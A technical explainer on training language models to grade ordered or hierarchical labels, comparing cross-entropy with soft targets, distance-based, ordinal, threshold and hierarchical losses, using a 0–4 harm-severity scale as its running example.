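# Preference optimisation (DPO, SimPO and ranking losses) compared with supervised fine-tuning on structured labels

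## Related labels and two ways to train on them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation both train a language model further after its general pretraining. SFT raises the probability of a given target output for each input. Preference optimisation learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training widens the gap between their probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures the change in that gap against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, while simple preference optimisation (SimPO) doesn't use a reference model. Preference optimisation became popular for training chat assistants, but it doesn't require long outputs. If the output is a single label from a fixed list, SFT and preference optimisation both train a classifier.

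Labels are often related, and some wrong labels are worse than others. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians applied the World Health Organization's harm framework to bad medical advice. Its levels are none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a grader prompt for rating harmfulness from 0 to 3. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sort prompts and responses into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme.

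The running example is a scale of the same kind, on which a model grades messages from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extreme harm). The message in the example has a true grade of 3. Model A gives the grades 0 to 4 the probabilities (0.02, 0.03, 0.35, 0.50, 0.10), and model B gives them (0.35, 0.10, 0.03, 0.50, 0.02). Both models put half their probability on the right grade and would answer 3. But most of A's remaining probability is on the adjacent grade, 2, while most of B's is on 0 (harmless).

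### How a language model gives a label a probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the prompt ends where the grade should come, and the logits of the tokens "0" to "4" are 0, 0.41, 2.86, 3.22 and 1.61. Their exponentials are about 1, 1.5, 17.5, 25 and 5. These add up to 50, and dividing each by 50 gives model A's probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all five would not change the probabilities.

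Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, used this scheme on payment records at Visa. They wrote each record as text and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to produce the token 0 or 1 after it. During training, the softmax ran over the whole vocabulary. At test time, they kept only the logits of the two label tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. The model caught 38.3% of positive cases at a fixed false-alarm rate, against 37.5% for Visa's production model, so classification through tokens can perform about as well as purpose-built classifiers.

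In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) restricted the softmax to the label tokens during training as well. Unlike training with a softmax over the full vocabulary, this does not teach the model to write a label rather than some other word, so the software has to exclude other words when the model answers.

Some labels are longer than one token. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, trained Llama models to check claims. In these models, SUPPORTS splits into S, UPPORT and S, and REFUTES into REF and UTES. The probability of the whole label is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Logarithms are easier to work with because they turn this product into a sum. Looking only at the first token can give the wrong answer, because De Lima and colleagues found that in rare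 cases the most likely first token belonged to the less likely label.

Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one special token per class to the vocabulary. They also reshuffle which token stands for which class from one training example to the next, so the model has to rely on the class descriptions in the prompt. This is probably a disadvantage for ordered grades, because the model can no longer use the order of the digits 0 to 4, which it has seen many times in pretraining, and must get the order from the descriptions instead.

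Synonyms cause a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. Words such as "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one because its probability is split between wordings. A model grading in words could split probability between "severe" and "serious". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the prediction while the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. SFT on fixed label strings reduces that outside probability.

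A classification head can replace the label tokens. It is a small layer that maps the model's internal summary of the input to one logit per class. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes this setup, whose softmax and training loss have the same form as those for label tokens. But the usual forms of DPO and SimPO compare the probabilities of written outputs, so labels written as tokens allow a cleaner comparison with SFT.

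### What plain cross-entropy leaves out

The usual loss for SFT is cross-entropy. For a target distribution $q$ and model probabilities $p$ it is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a single correct label, $q$ is 1 on that label and 0 elsewhere, so the sum reduces to minus the log-probability of the correct label. For models A and B that is −log 0.50, or 0.693 with natural logarithms. The loss is the same for both because it does not depend on how they divide the other half of the probability among the wrong labels.

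Distance gives a different result. If the cost of an answer is the number of grades between it and the truth, model A's expected distance is

0.02 × 3 + 0.03 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.57,

and the same sum for model B comes to 1.30. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities. Ding and colleagues consider platforms of differing strictness, which draw the line between safe and unsafe at different tiers. A platform that blocks everything from grade 2 upwards would add up the last three probabilities and get 0.95 from model A, but only 0.55 from model B.

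The gradient determines how a training step moves the logits. For cross-entropy with a single correct label, the derivative with respect to a wrong grade's logit is that grade's current probability. In model A, training on this message therefore pushes grade 2 down with weight 0.35 and grade 0 with weight 0.02. The near miss gets most of the correction because it happens to hold most of the probability assigned to wrong grades. Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu (2020) write in *Leveraging Class Hierarchies with Metric-Guided Prototype Learning* that the loss "treats all other classes equally".

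A model trained this way can still learn something about the order of the grades, although the loss does not require it. Pretraining supplies some of this information, and grade 3 messages tend to read more like grade 2 messages than like harmless ones. Dou and colleagues report a related effect for inputs. Their model's predictions reflected the order of dollar amounts, even though the tokeniser splits numbers into strings of digits that carry no explicit order.

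A ready-made model can't be relied on to spread its probability as sensibly as model A. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, read the answer logits of four untuned models as distributions over star ratings and sentiment levels. The top probability averaged between 0.92 and 0.96. But the top answer of their main model, which has 7 billion parameters, was right for only 66% to 75% of Amazon reviews, depending on the product, and for 32% of video transcripts on a seven-level sentiment scale. Its cross-entropy on the transcripts was 5.81, worse than the 1.95 it would have scored by giving all seven levels equal probability. This is poor calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities don't match how often it is right, and it leaves little usable information in the probabilities of the lower-ranked grades.

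### Label structure as a table of costs

A cost table has a row for each true label and a column for each predicted one, and each cell gives the cost of predicting that column's label when the row's label is true. The diagonal is normally zero. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the decision rule, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost, weighting the cost under each possible true label by that label's probability given the input. The table below shows the row for true grade 3 under five assumptions about the labels, with the expected cost of each model's probabilities.

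| Assumption about the labels | Cost of answering 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered classes | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal steps | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| Squared steps | 9, 4, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 3.60 |
| Grading too low costs double | 6, 4, 2, 0, 1 | 1.04 | 2.58 |
| Tree: 0–1 allowed, 2–4 removed | 4, 4, 2, 0, 2 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

Plain cross-entropy suits unordered classes. If the labels are languages or product codes and no confusion is worse than another, every mistake gets a penalty of 1 and models A and B are equally good.

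Ordered grades imply only that the penalty for a wrong answer should rise as the answer moves further from the true grade in either direction, not how fast it should rise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places ordinal regression, the statistical treatment of such labels, between classification with unrelated categories and regression on continuous numbers, and gives mild, moderate and severe as an example.

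Measuring distances between grades requires a further assumption. Numbering the World Health Organization's classes 0 to 4 and subtracting implies that severe harm is as far from death as no harm is from mild harm, which few clinicians would accept. Equal steps are a default for when nobody has stated how serious each error is, and the choice can change decisions. If the penalty is the distance between the answer and the true grade, model B's best answer is still grade 3, though barely. If the penalty is the square of that distance, the best answer becomes grade 2, because it is the compromise between the model's two peaks at 0 and 3, even though the model gives it a probability of only 3%.

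Grading too low and grading too high need not carry the same penalty either. A moderation team may well find it worse to allow a threat than to hold back a harmless joke. In the fourth row of the table, the penalty for grading too low is twice the penalty for grading too high.

Labels form a hierarchy when categories fall into groups. Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu measure the severity of a mistake by the length of the shortest path between the two classes in the tree. In the last row of the table, grades 2, 3 and 4 share a branch, so a mistake among them has a path of two steps, one up and one down. A mistake that crosses to the other branch has a path of four. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) instead uses the height of the lowest common ancestor, which is how far up the tree one must go to find a group containing both labels. According to that paper, the height is best read on a logarithmic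 scale, since the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height.

Some items have no single true label to look up in the table. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a competition on data that keep every annotator's answer (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Four people rated one reply for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6 and answered 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the label is a distribution with half its weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3. For another item, annotators rated whether two questions were paraphrases on a scale from −5 to 5 and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, is more than two points from every answer, so using it as the label would represent none of the annotators' opinions.

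A cost table also works for distributions if its entries weight each move of probability from one grade to another. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest weighted total needed to turn the model's distribution into the annotators'. Leonardelli and colleagues weight each move on their ordered scales by the absolute difference between the two positions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses the same distance for survey answers, since a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count for less than a shift to "strongly disagree". When all annotators agree, the Wasserstein distance equals the expected distance, which is 0.57 for model A and 1.30 for model B. If instead three annotators in ten gave the message grade 2, six gave it grade 3 and one gave it grade 4, the distances become 0.17 and 1.06. Even plain cross-entropy separates the models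 against this target, at 0.96 and 1.86, which is the idea behind soft targets.

### Measures for graded predictions

Most measures use only the model's final answer. An example with ten messages, two of each grade, shows how these measures differ. Two graders each get eight messages right. The first grader labels one grade 2 message as a 3 and one grade 3 message as a 2. The second labels one grade 0 message as a 3 and one grade 3 message as a 0.

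| Measure | Swaps 2 and 3 | Swaps 0 and 3 | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | no |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | no |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.60 | yes |
| Accuracy within one grade | 1.00 | 0.80 | only at the cut-off |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.55 | yes |

For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 averages it over the classes. Macro F1 is useful when some classes are rare, because a model cannot score well by ignoring them. But it counts a grade 3 message as equally missed whether the model predicts 0 or 2.

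Mean absolute error is the average number of grades between prediction and truth, and lower is better. Accuracy within one grade counts a prediction as correct if it is at most one grade off. This metric is easy to explain, but it is also easy to satisfy on a short scale. Someone who always answers 2 on the 0 to 4 scale is within one grade for three of the five levels. It also treats a miss by two grades the same as a miss by four.

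Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the truth. Pearson's version uses the numbers, Spearman's uses their ranks, and Kendall's counts pairs in the right order. All three depend on order but are unaffected by constant shifts. A grader that marks every message exactly one grade too low has a Pearson correlation of 1 and an accuracy of 0. *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Li, Sun and Liang, 2025) describes an entry to a competition that scored emotion categories by F1 and emotion intensities by Pearson correlation, so a constant shift in the predicted intensities would not have lowered the score.

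Quadratic weighted kappa does penalise the shift. It is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

where $O$ counts how often each pair of true and predicted grades occurs, and $E$ holds the counts one would expect if truth and prediction were independent but each grade kept its overall frequency. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance, as *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) explains. Some definitions, such as the one in *MetaPersona* (2026), also divide the weights by $(K-1)^2$ for a scale of $K$ grades. The factor cancels, so the two versions agree. Since the weights are squared, one miss by three grades costs as much as nine misses by one. For the grader that is always one too low, on messages spread evenly over grades 1 to 4, kappa is 0.71. Because the denominator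 depends on how often each grade occurs, kappas from differently balanced test sets are hard to compare.

None of these measures separates models A and B on the example message, because both answer 3. For that one needs a measure of the probabilities, and the ranked probability score is the standard one for ordered labels. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, defines it as

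$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i}(p_j - y_j)\Big)^2$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true grade and 0 otherwise. The inner sum compares cumulative probabilities: how much the model has placed up to a given grade, and how much it should have. Model A scores 0.043 and model B 0.139, and lower is better. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors grade by grade without accumulating them, gives both models 0.384, because B's wrong probabilities are A's in a different order.

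Galdran tested the ranked probability score on two sets of medical images by discarding the worst-scored predictions step by step. Kappa on the remaining images rose faster than with the Brier score or cross-entropy. The result is a little circular, since kappa and the ranked probability score both penalise predictions more the further they are from the true grade, but it does show that the score identifies the mistakes that graders of disease care about. Galdran also found that the score is biased towards symmetrical predictions. With three grades and the middle one true, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) scores better than (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), although the latter gives the right grade more probability.

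### One message, two training records

The example message could be "I know which bus you take. Stay home on Friday." Annotators have given it grade 3. The same labelled item can yield a record for either method:

| | SFT record | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Grade this message for harm, 0 to 4", and the message | the same |
| Output to favour | 3 | 3 (chosen) |
| Output to compare it with | none | 0 (rejected) |

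Li and colleagues built their data this way. The SFT target was the correct set of emotion scores, and the rejected output was the same text with one or more scores changed at random.

The SFT record gives the correct grade but no information about the other four. The preference pair adds one comparison, that 3 is preferred to 0, but no information about grade 2. If the random change had produced a 2 instead of a 0, the pair would differ only in that digit, and nothing in it would indicate that the rejected answer was a near miss.

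A preference pair can rank one wrong answer above another, which a single target cannot do. Sebastian Raschka notes that the chosen response need not be the only valid answer and may simply be the better of two weak candidates. If the true grade is 3, for example, a pair can have 2 as the chosen grade and 0 as the rejected one. Five grades make ten possible pairs, and if the steps between grades are equal, nine of them have a better and a worse member (grades 2 and 4 tie). Together, the nine pairs give the order of the mistakes, but not how much worse one mistake is than another. A model trained to prefer 2 to 0 may also end up giving 2 too much probability.

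The choice between the methods therefore depends on which training signal contains the information that grade 2 is a smaller mistake than grade 0. Annotators' disagreements may contain some of it. Otherwise, the person who builds the training set or writes the loss has to add it.

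## Supervised losses that use order or hierarchy

Supervised fine-tuning can use a cost table to change either the target or the penalty. Changing the target means training the model to give some probability to grades near the true one. Changing the penalty means keeping a single correct grade but penalising probability on distant grades more than on near ones. The table below shows how several such losses treat the example message, whose true grade is 3. The last column shows how strongly, and in which direction, one training step would move each of model B's logits. A positive number raises a grade's logit and a negative one lowers it.

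| Loss | Model A | Model B | Push on B's grades 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.35, −0.10, −0.03, +0.50, −0.02 |
| Soft target | 1.35 | 1.97 | −0.32, −0.03, +0.16, +0.02, +0.17 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.57 | 1.30 | −0.60, −0.07, +0.01, +0.65, +0.01 |
| Ordinal log-loss | 0.66 | 1.55 | −0.95, −0.03, +0.03, +0.94, +0.02 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy | 0.27 | 0.40 | −0.21, −0.06, −0.01, +0.28, 0.00 |

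The rows use different scales, so values should only be compared between the two models within a row. Every loss except plain cross-entropy is lower for model A. The three losses in the middle also raise the probabilities of grades 2 and 4 in model B, because moving probability there from grade 0 makes the model's errors smaller.

### Soft targets

A soft target gives each grade a share that shrinks with its distance from the true grade $y$:

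$$q_k = \frac{e^{-\beta d(k,y)}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d(j,y)}}$$

If distance is measured in grades and β is 1, the target for grade 3 is (0.026, 0.070, 0.192, 0.521, 0.192). The loss is ordinary cross-entropy against this target, which comes to 1.35 for model A and 1.97 for model B. The lowest possible loss is 1.25, the entropy of the target, which a model reaches by matching the target exactly.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a grade's logit is $p_k - q_k$. Model B gives grade 0 a probability of 0.35 where the target has 0.026, so training lowers that grade's logit sharply. Grade 3's logit barely changes, because the target is 0.521 and the model already gives 0.50. A soft target therefore limits the model's confidence in the correct answer. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider this a drawback in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, because a model that puts all its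 probability on the correct label no longer gets the lowest loss.

The limit depends on β and on the correct grade's position in the scale. At β = 2, the target for grade 3 puts 0.77 on the correct grade, and with a very large β the loss becomes plain cross-entropy. At β = 1, the target puts 0.64 on the correct grade when that is grade 4, but only 0.50 when it is grade 2, because grade 2 has neighbours on both sides.

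Soft targets require a measure of how far apart the labels are and training code that accepts a probability distribution over label tokens. A fine-tuning service that accepts only text targets can't use them directly. They are simplest when each label is one token, because the whole target then applies at a single position.

Ordinary label smoothing also takes some probability away from the correct label, but spreads it evenly. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and five grades, the target for grade 3 is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.92, 0.02), and models A and B both score 0.85. Smoothing can discourage overconfidence, but it doesn't indicate which mistakes are worse.

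*Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) develops DIST2Loss, which uses distance-based soft targets to train language models. It keeps the usual cross-entropy and adds the divergence between the soft target and the model's probabilities, with a weight of 0.1. For digits, the distance is the squared difference. The combined loss has the same effect as cross-entropy against a blend of ten parts hard target and one part soft target. For grade 3, the blend puts about 0.96 on the correct grade and 0.02 on each neighbour, so it lowers the model's confidence much less than a soft target alone.

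The task closest to severity grading was reward modelling, in which a model scores the quality of answers. Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 21,000 rated answers. The main score ran from 0 to 20, and at test time they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. On RewardBench, which checks whether the better of two answers gets the higher score, accuracy rose from 75.3% with plain SFT to 85.3%. The averaging may explain part of the gain, because it uses the probabilities of all the scores, which the loss changes.

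The gains on other tasks were smaller. Accuracy at locating objects in images rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points. On the harder of two robot manipulation tests, success rose from 46.2% to 51.5% with about 1,000 training examples, but only from 84.6% to 86.1% with about 100,000. A loss that supplies prior knowledge would be expected to help less as training data increases.

The comparison with label smoothing is less clear than the paper suggests. It uses a toy task in which a 1-billion-parameter model is given three points on a line and predicts a fourth. Mean absolute error was 0.113 with SFT, 0.099 when label smoothing replaced the distance-based target, and 0.092 with the full method. The paper calls the gap between label smoothing and the full method wide, but it is less than half the standard deviation across ten runs (about 0.016).

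A second check, which assigned the distances between reward scores at random, is more convincing. Accuracy was 76.0%, almost the same as with plain SFT, so a softer target alone was not enough and the distances had to be meaningful. Accuracy also depended heavily on the weight of the added term. It was 85.3% at the default of 0.1, but 77.8% at 0.2 and 80.7% at 0.02. The reward-model results come from single or limited runs, so a gain of ten points is probably more than another project should expect.

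The soft target can also be interpreted as the distribution that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for entropy (spreading probability out), where the reward for an answer is minus its distance from the truth. DPO starts from a related objective, which replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chung and colleagues can write down the best distribution directly because they know the reward of every label, whereas preference data only compares some of the outputs.

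### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance. For ordered grades one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities of the model and of the target. When there is one correct grade, it equals the expected distance:

$$\sum_k p_k\,|k-y|$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to a grade's logit is the grade's probability times the amount by which its distance from the correct grade exceeds the model's current average distance. In model B the average is 1.30, so training lowers the logit of grade 0, which is three steps away, and slightly raises the logits of grades 2 and 4, which are one step away.

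Because of the factor $p_k$, earth mover's distance barely corrects a model that is confidently wrong. Suppose a model puts 0.996 on grade 0, the grade farthest from the correct one, and 0.001 on each of the others. Cross-entropy raises the correct grade's logit with a strength of 0.999, but earth mover's distance raises it with a strength of only 0.003. This is a good reason to add the distance to cross-entropy instead of using it alone.

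Minimising this loss also trains the model to be certain where people disagree. Suppose that, among similar messages, 30% are labelled grade 2, 60% grade 3 and 10% grade 4. The expected distance is smallest when the model puts all its probability on grade 3, the median. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of this loss on digits, saying that it produces distributions that are too sharp, and considers those of DIST2Loss too flat.

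If the differences between cumulative probabilities are squared, the expected loss is lowest when the model reports the true shares of 30%, 60% and 10%, rather than when it puts all the probability on the median grade. The squared loss is 0.17 for model A and 0.56 for model B, which for five grades is four times the ranked probability score. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this loss for image classifiers, both alone and added to another loss. *NIMA* (2017) used it to train a model to predict the distribution of people's ratings of a photograph.

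In language models, most of this work concerns digits. Zausinger and colleagues proposed the number token loss in 2025, which adds earth mover's distance to cross-entropy wherever the correct token is a number. According to *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), the added term restricts the model's probabilities to the number tokens, converts each token to its value and computes the expected absolute error. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a variant that squares the error of the model's average prediction, which is a way to train a model to predict numerical scores.

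*HouseholdBench* (2026) tests the number token loss on predictions of household economic behaviour. Adding this loss to SFT improved results on numeric and probability tasks and reduced total variation, a measure of the gap between two distributions, by 7% to 19% across two models. It increased computation by about 1%.

*Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy on digits with earth mover's distance. Across five language models, accuracy on arithmetic changed by between −0.1 and +2.3 percentage points. At locating objects in images, three models improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The full method, which also gives leading digits more weight and compares whole numbers, had a larger effect. One model read clocks correctly 76.2% of the time with cross-entropy, 75.1% with earth mover's distance and 87.4%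 with the full method.

Comparing numbers as a whole matters because measuring distance digit by digit can mislead. In an example from Fei and colleagues, the true value is 0.98. A prediction of 1.98 has three of the four tokens right, while 1.01, which is much closer, has only one. A scale from 0 to 4 avoids this problem, but a scale from 0 to 100 may not, since 39 and 40 differ in both digits. Some tokenisers, including Llama 3's, store common multi-digit numbers as single tokens, which makes it possible to define the distance between whole scores.

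### Ordinal log-loss

Ordinal log-loss, which Castagnos and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalises each wrong grade separately:

$$-\sum_{k \neq y} |k-y|^{\alpha}\,\log(1-p_k)$$

Here α determines how fast the penalty grows with distance. At α = 1 the loss is 0.66 for model A and 1.55 for model B, and at α = 2 it is 0.84 and 4.35. This loss grows without limit as a wrong grade's probability approaches one, whereas earth mover's distance cannot exceed the length of the scale. The confidently wrong model from the earlier example therefore gets a strong correction. Training raises the correct grade with a strength of 0.75, compared with 0.003 for earth mover's distance.

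However, the correction is poorly targeted. In that example, it also raises grades 1, 2 and 4 with a strength of about 0.75, because the formula penalises wrong answers and has no term for the correct one. Adding cross-entropy supplies that term. Kasa and colleagues found that ordinal log-loss did best on distance-based measures but usually reduced F1 somewhat, and then tested a weighted average of ordinal log-loss and cross-entropy.

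For classifiers trained on Amazon reviews, one of three datasets tested, the combined loss reduced mean squared error from 0.904 to 0.819 with TinyBERT, a very small model, and from 0.675 to 0.634 with the larger BERT-base. F1 stayed the same or rose slightly. The loss helped BERT-base more when only a tenth of the training data was used, reducing its error from 0.835 to 0.708.

Model size had a larger effect. Llama 7B, trained with the ordinary loss to write the label, had a mean squared error of 0.509 on the same reviews. Kasa and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters little when one can use a large model. That is plausible, but they didn't train Llama with an ordinal loss, so it's unclear whether one would have reduced its error further.

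Their experiments suggest that a language model infers the order of labels partly from the meaning of the label words. On movie reviews with five levels of sentiment, replacing the labels with unrelated words such as "cat" and "lion" raised Llama's mean absolute error from 0.407 to 0.433. Meaningful label names are therefore worth trying before a new loss, since using them takes no extra work.

*Enhancing Depression Detection via Question-wise Modality Fusion* (2025) calls ordinal log-loss unsuitable for imbalanced data, where some grades are rare, and multiplies it by a weight for the true class. In its tests on depression questionnaires, weighting raised the concordance correlation, which measures agreement between predicted and true scores, from 0.656 to 0.685, but it also raised mean absolute error from 3.89 to 4.11. Whether to add class weights therefore depends on which measure matters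 more.

### Thresholds on a single score

Soft targets and distance penalties both require someone to choose the distances. Threshold models learn the spacing between grades from data. The model computes a single severity score $s$, and four increasing thresholds $\zeta_0$ to $\zeta_3$ divide the number line into five grades. In the ordered logit model,

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

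and the probability of a single grade is the difference between two neighbouring values. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a score of 2, the five probabilities are about (0.01, 0.04, 0.22, 0.46, 0.27). With these thresholds the probabilities have a single peak whatever the score, so this model could not produce model B's split between harmless and severe. Thresholds that lie very close together can give two peaks, one at each end of the scale.

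The usual loss is minus the log-probability of the true grade. Its derivative with respect to the score is the probability above the true grade minus the probability below it. Training therefore raises the score when more probability lies below the true grade than above it, and the derivative's magnitude never exceeds 1.

The all-threshold loss instead adds up a penalty for every threshold:

$$\sum_{k<y} -\log\sigma(s-\zeta_k) \;+\; \sum_{k\ge y} -\log\sigma(\zeta_k-s)$$

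The score of a grade 3 message should lie above the first three thresholds and below the fourth. If it is below all four, each of the first three pulls it upwards.

| Score of a grade 3 message | Most likely grade | Ordered logit loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| −4 | 0 | 5.15 | 9.37 |

The all-threshold loss penalises the distant error more, but the ordered logit model gives probabilities for the grades directly. *Continuously Generalized Ordinal Regression for Linear and Deep Models* (2022) compares these losses in small demonstrations and finds that models trained with them can learn quite different boundaries when data are limited, even if the labels really are ordered.

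Both losses need regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers from growing too large. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that without it the best solution is unbounded. Once every training example lies between the right thresholds, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss. They apply the losses to the strength of preferences between two answers, but the same thing happens with severity grades.

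Threshold models have two further disadvantages. The first is that a single score must summarise everything about the message. Kasa and colleagues say this is why an older method, which computes all the class probabilities from one number, learns much less well, and the ordered logit model has the same bottleneck. The second is that these models need a special output layer in place of label tokens, so they are harder to compare with DPO or SimPO on equal terms.

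### Hierarchical cross-entropy

For labels in a tree, one can split the probability of a label into a chain of choices. If grades 0 and 1 belong to the branch "allowed" and grades 2 to 4 to "removed", the probability of grade 3 is the probability of "removed" times the probability of grade 3 within that branch. Hierarchical cross-entropy, which *Making Better Mistakes* introduced for images, gives each choice its own weight:

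$$-\sum_{l} \lambda_l \,\log p(C_l \mid \text{parent of } C_l), \qquad \lambda_l = e^{-\alpha h_l}$$

The sum runs over the nodes $C_l$ on the path to the true label, and $h_l$ is a node's depth below the root. At α = 0, all the weights are 1 and the sum is plain cross-entropy. A larger α increases the weight of broad choices near the root relative to finer ones.

At α = 0.5, the choice of branch has a weight of 0.61 and the choice of label within it has a weight of 0.37. Model A gives the "removed" branch a probability of 0.95 and grade 3 a probability of 0.53 within that branch. Model B gives them 0.55 and 0.91. Both models therefore give grade 3 an overall probability of 0.50, but the weighted loss is 0.27 for A and 0.40 for B, because B is less certain about the branch, which has the larger weight. In model A, training lowers grade 0, which is outside the branch, with a strength of 0.61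 per unit of probability, and grade 2, which is inside it, with a strength of 0.36. The loss needs a tree in which each label has one parent. It doesn't need a special output layer, because the probability of a branch is the sum of its label probabilities.

*Making Better Mistakes* tested hierarchical cross-entropy and soft targets based on distance in the class tree, using two image collections with 608 and 1,010 classes. Strong settings made the average mistake less severe but caused more mistakes. On the 608-class collection, hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5 reduced the average severity of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the share of wrong answers from 31.6% to 37.2%.

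Averaging severity over mistakes alone makes this result look better than it is, because a model can lower that average by adding many mild mistakes to the serious ones it already makes. When correct answers count as zero, the average severity over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.45 for the model with "better mistakes". Gentle settings did better. On the second collection, α = 0.1 reduced the average over all images from 1.07 to 1.03 and left the error rate at 44.0%.

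Another way to use the tree is to train a classifier at every level. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports that applying cross-entropy at all levels makes the finest predictions less accurate. Its method applies cross-entropy only at the finest level and uses a separate term to make the coarser predictions agree with the finest ones.

*Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models that connect images and text using two loss terms. One encourages consistent predictions from the broadest category to the narrowest, and the other gives a little probability to labels that share a parent with the correct one. In four domains, the combination improved accuracy over the whole category path and reduced contradictions between levels. The method assumes a complete and balanced tree, which many real category systems don't have.

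A label tree written by people may not suit the model. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (Golde, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rename, merge, split and reorder categories. The revised trees raised F1 by up to 2.9 points on three text classification benchmarks, and they matched the confusions that classifiers actually made more closely than the human trees did. Revising the tree is useful when it is only a training aid. If the branches stand for "allowed" and "removed", a revision that makes classification easier could change the policy, so those branches should stay fixed.

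### Training on all the annotators' answers

When several people label each item, their answers can serve as a soft target, with no need to assume distances between grades. If three of ten annotators choose grade 2, six choose grade 3 and one chooses grade 4, the target is (0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The loss is again cross-entropy, and the derivative for each grade is the model's probability minus the share of annotators who chose it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this over majority vote, because training on a single label teaches a model to express certainty about items that people find ambiguous.

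In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers to opinion surveys. The input was a multiple-choice question, and the target for the next token was the share of respondents who chose each letter. On questions outside the training set, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey results was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model over the whole dataset. Rescaling the untrained model's logits with a single temperature reduced its distance to 0.17. Training therefore did more than correct overconfidence, even though the loss did not use the order of the answers.

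Jo also found that a model trained on the distribution of answers to a television quiz lost some of its ability to write creatively. This would hardly matter for a model that only grades messages, but it could for one that also talks to users.

Standard SFT software can train on these distributions even if it accepts only one target per record. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that drawing one annotator's answer at random for each training pass gives the same gradient, on average, as using the full distribution. In the paper's image tests, with about 2,000 evaluation examples per run, the two approaches did equally well when they used all the annotators' answers. Cross-entropy against the annotators was 0.505 with sampled labels, 0.510 with soft targets and 0.728 with majority vote. Accuracy differed much less, at 87.0%, 86.9% and 85.7% in the same order.

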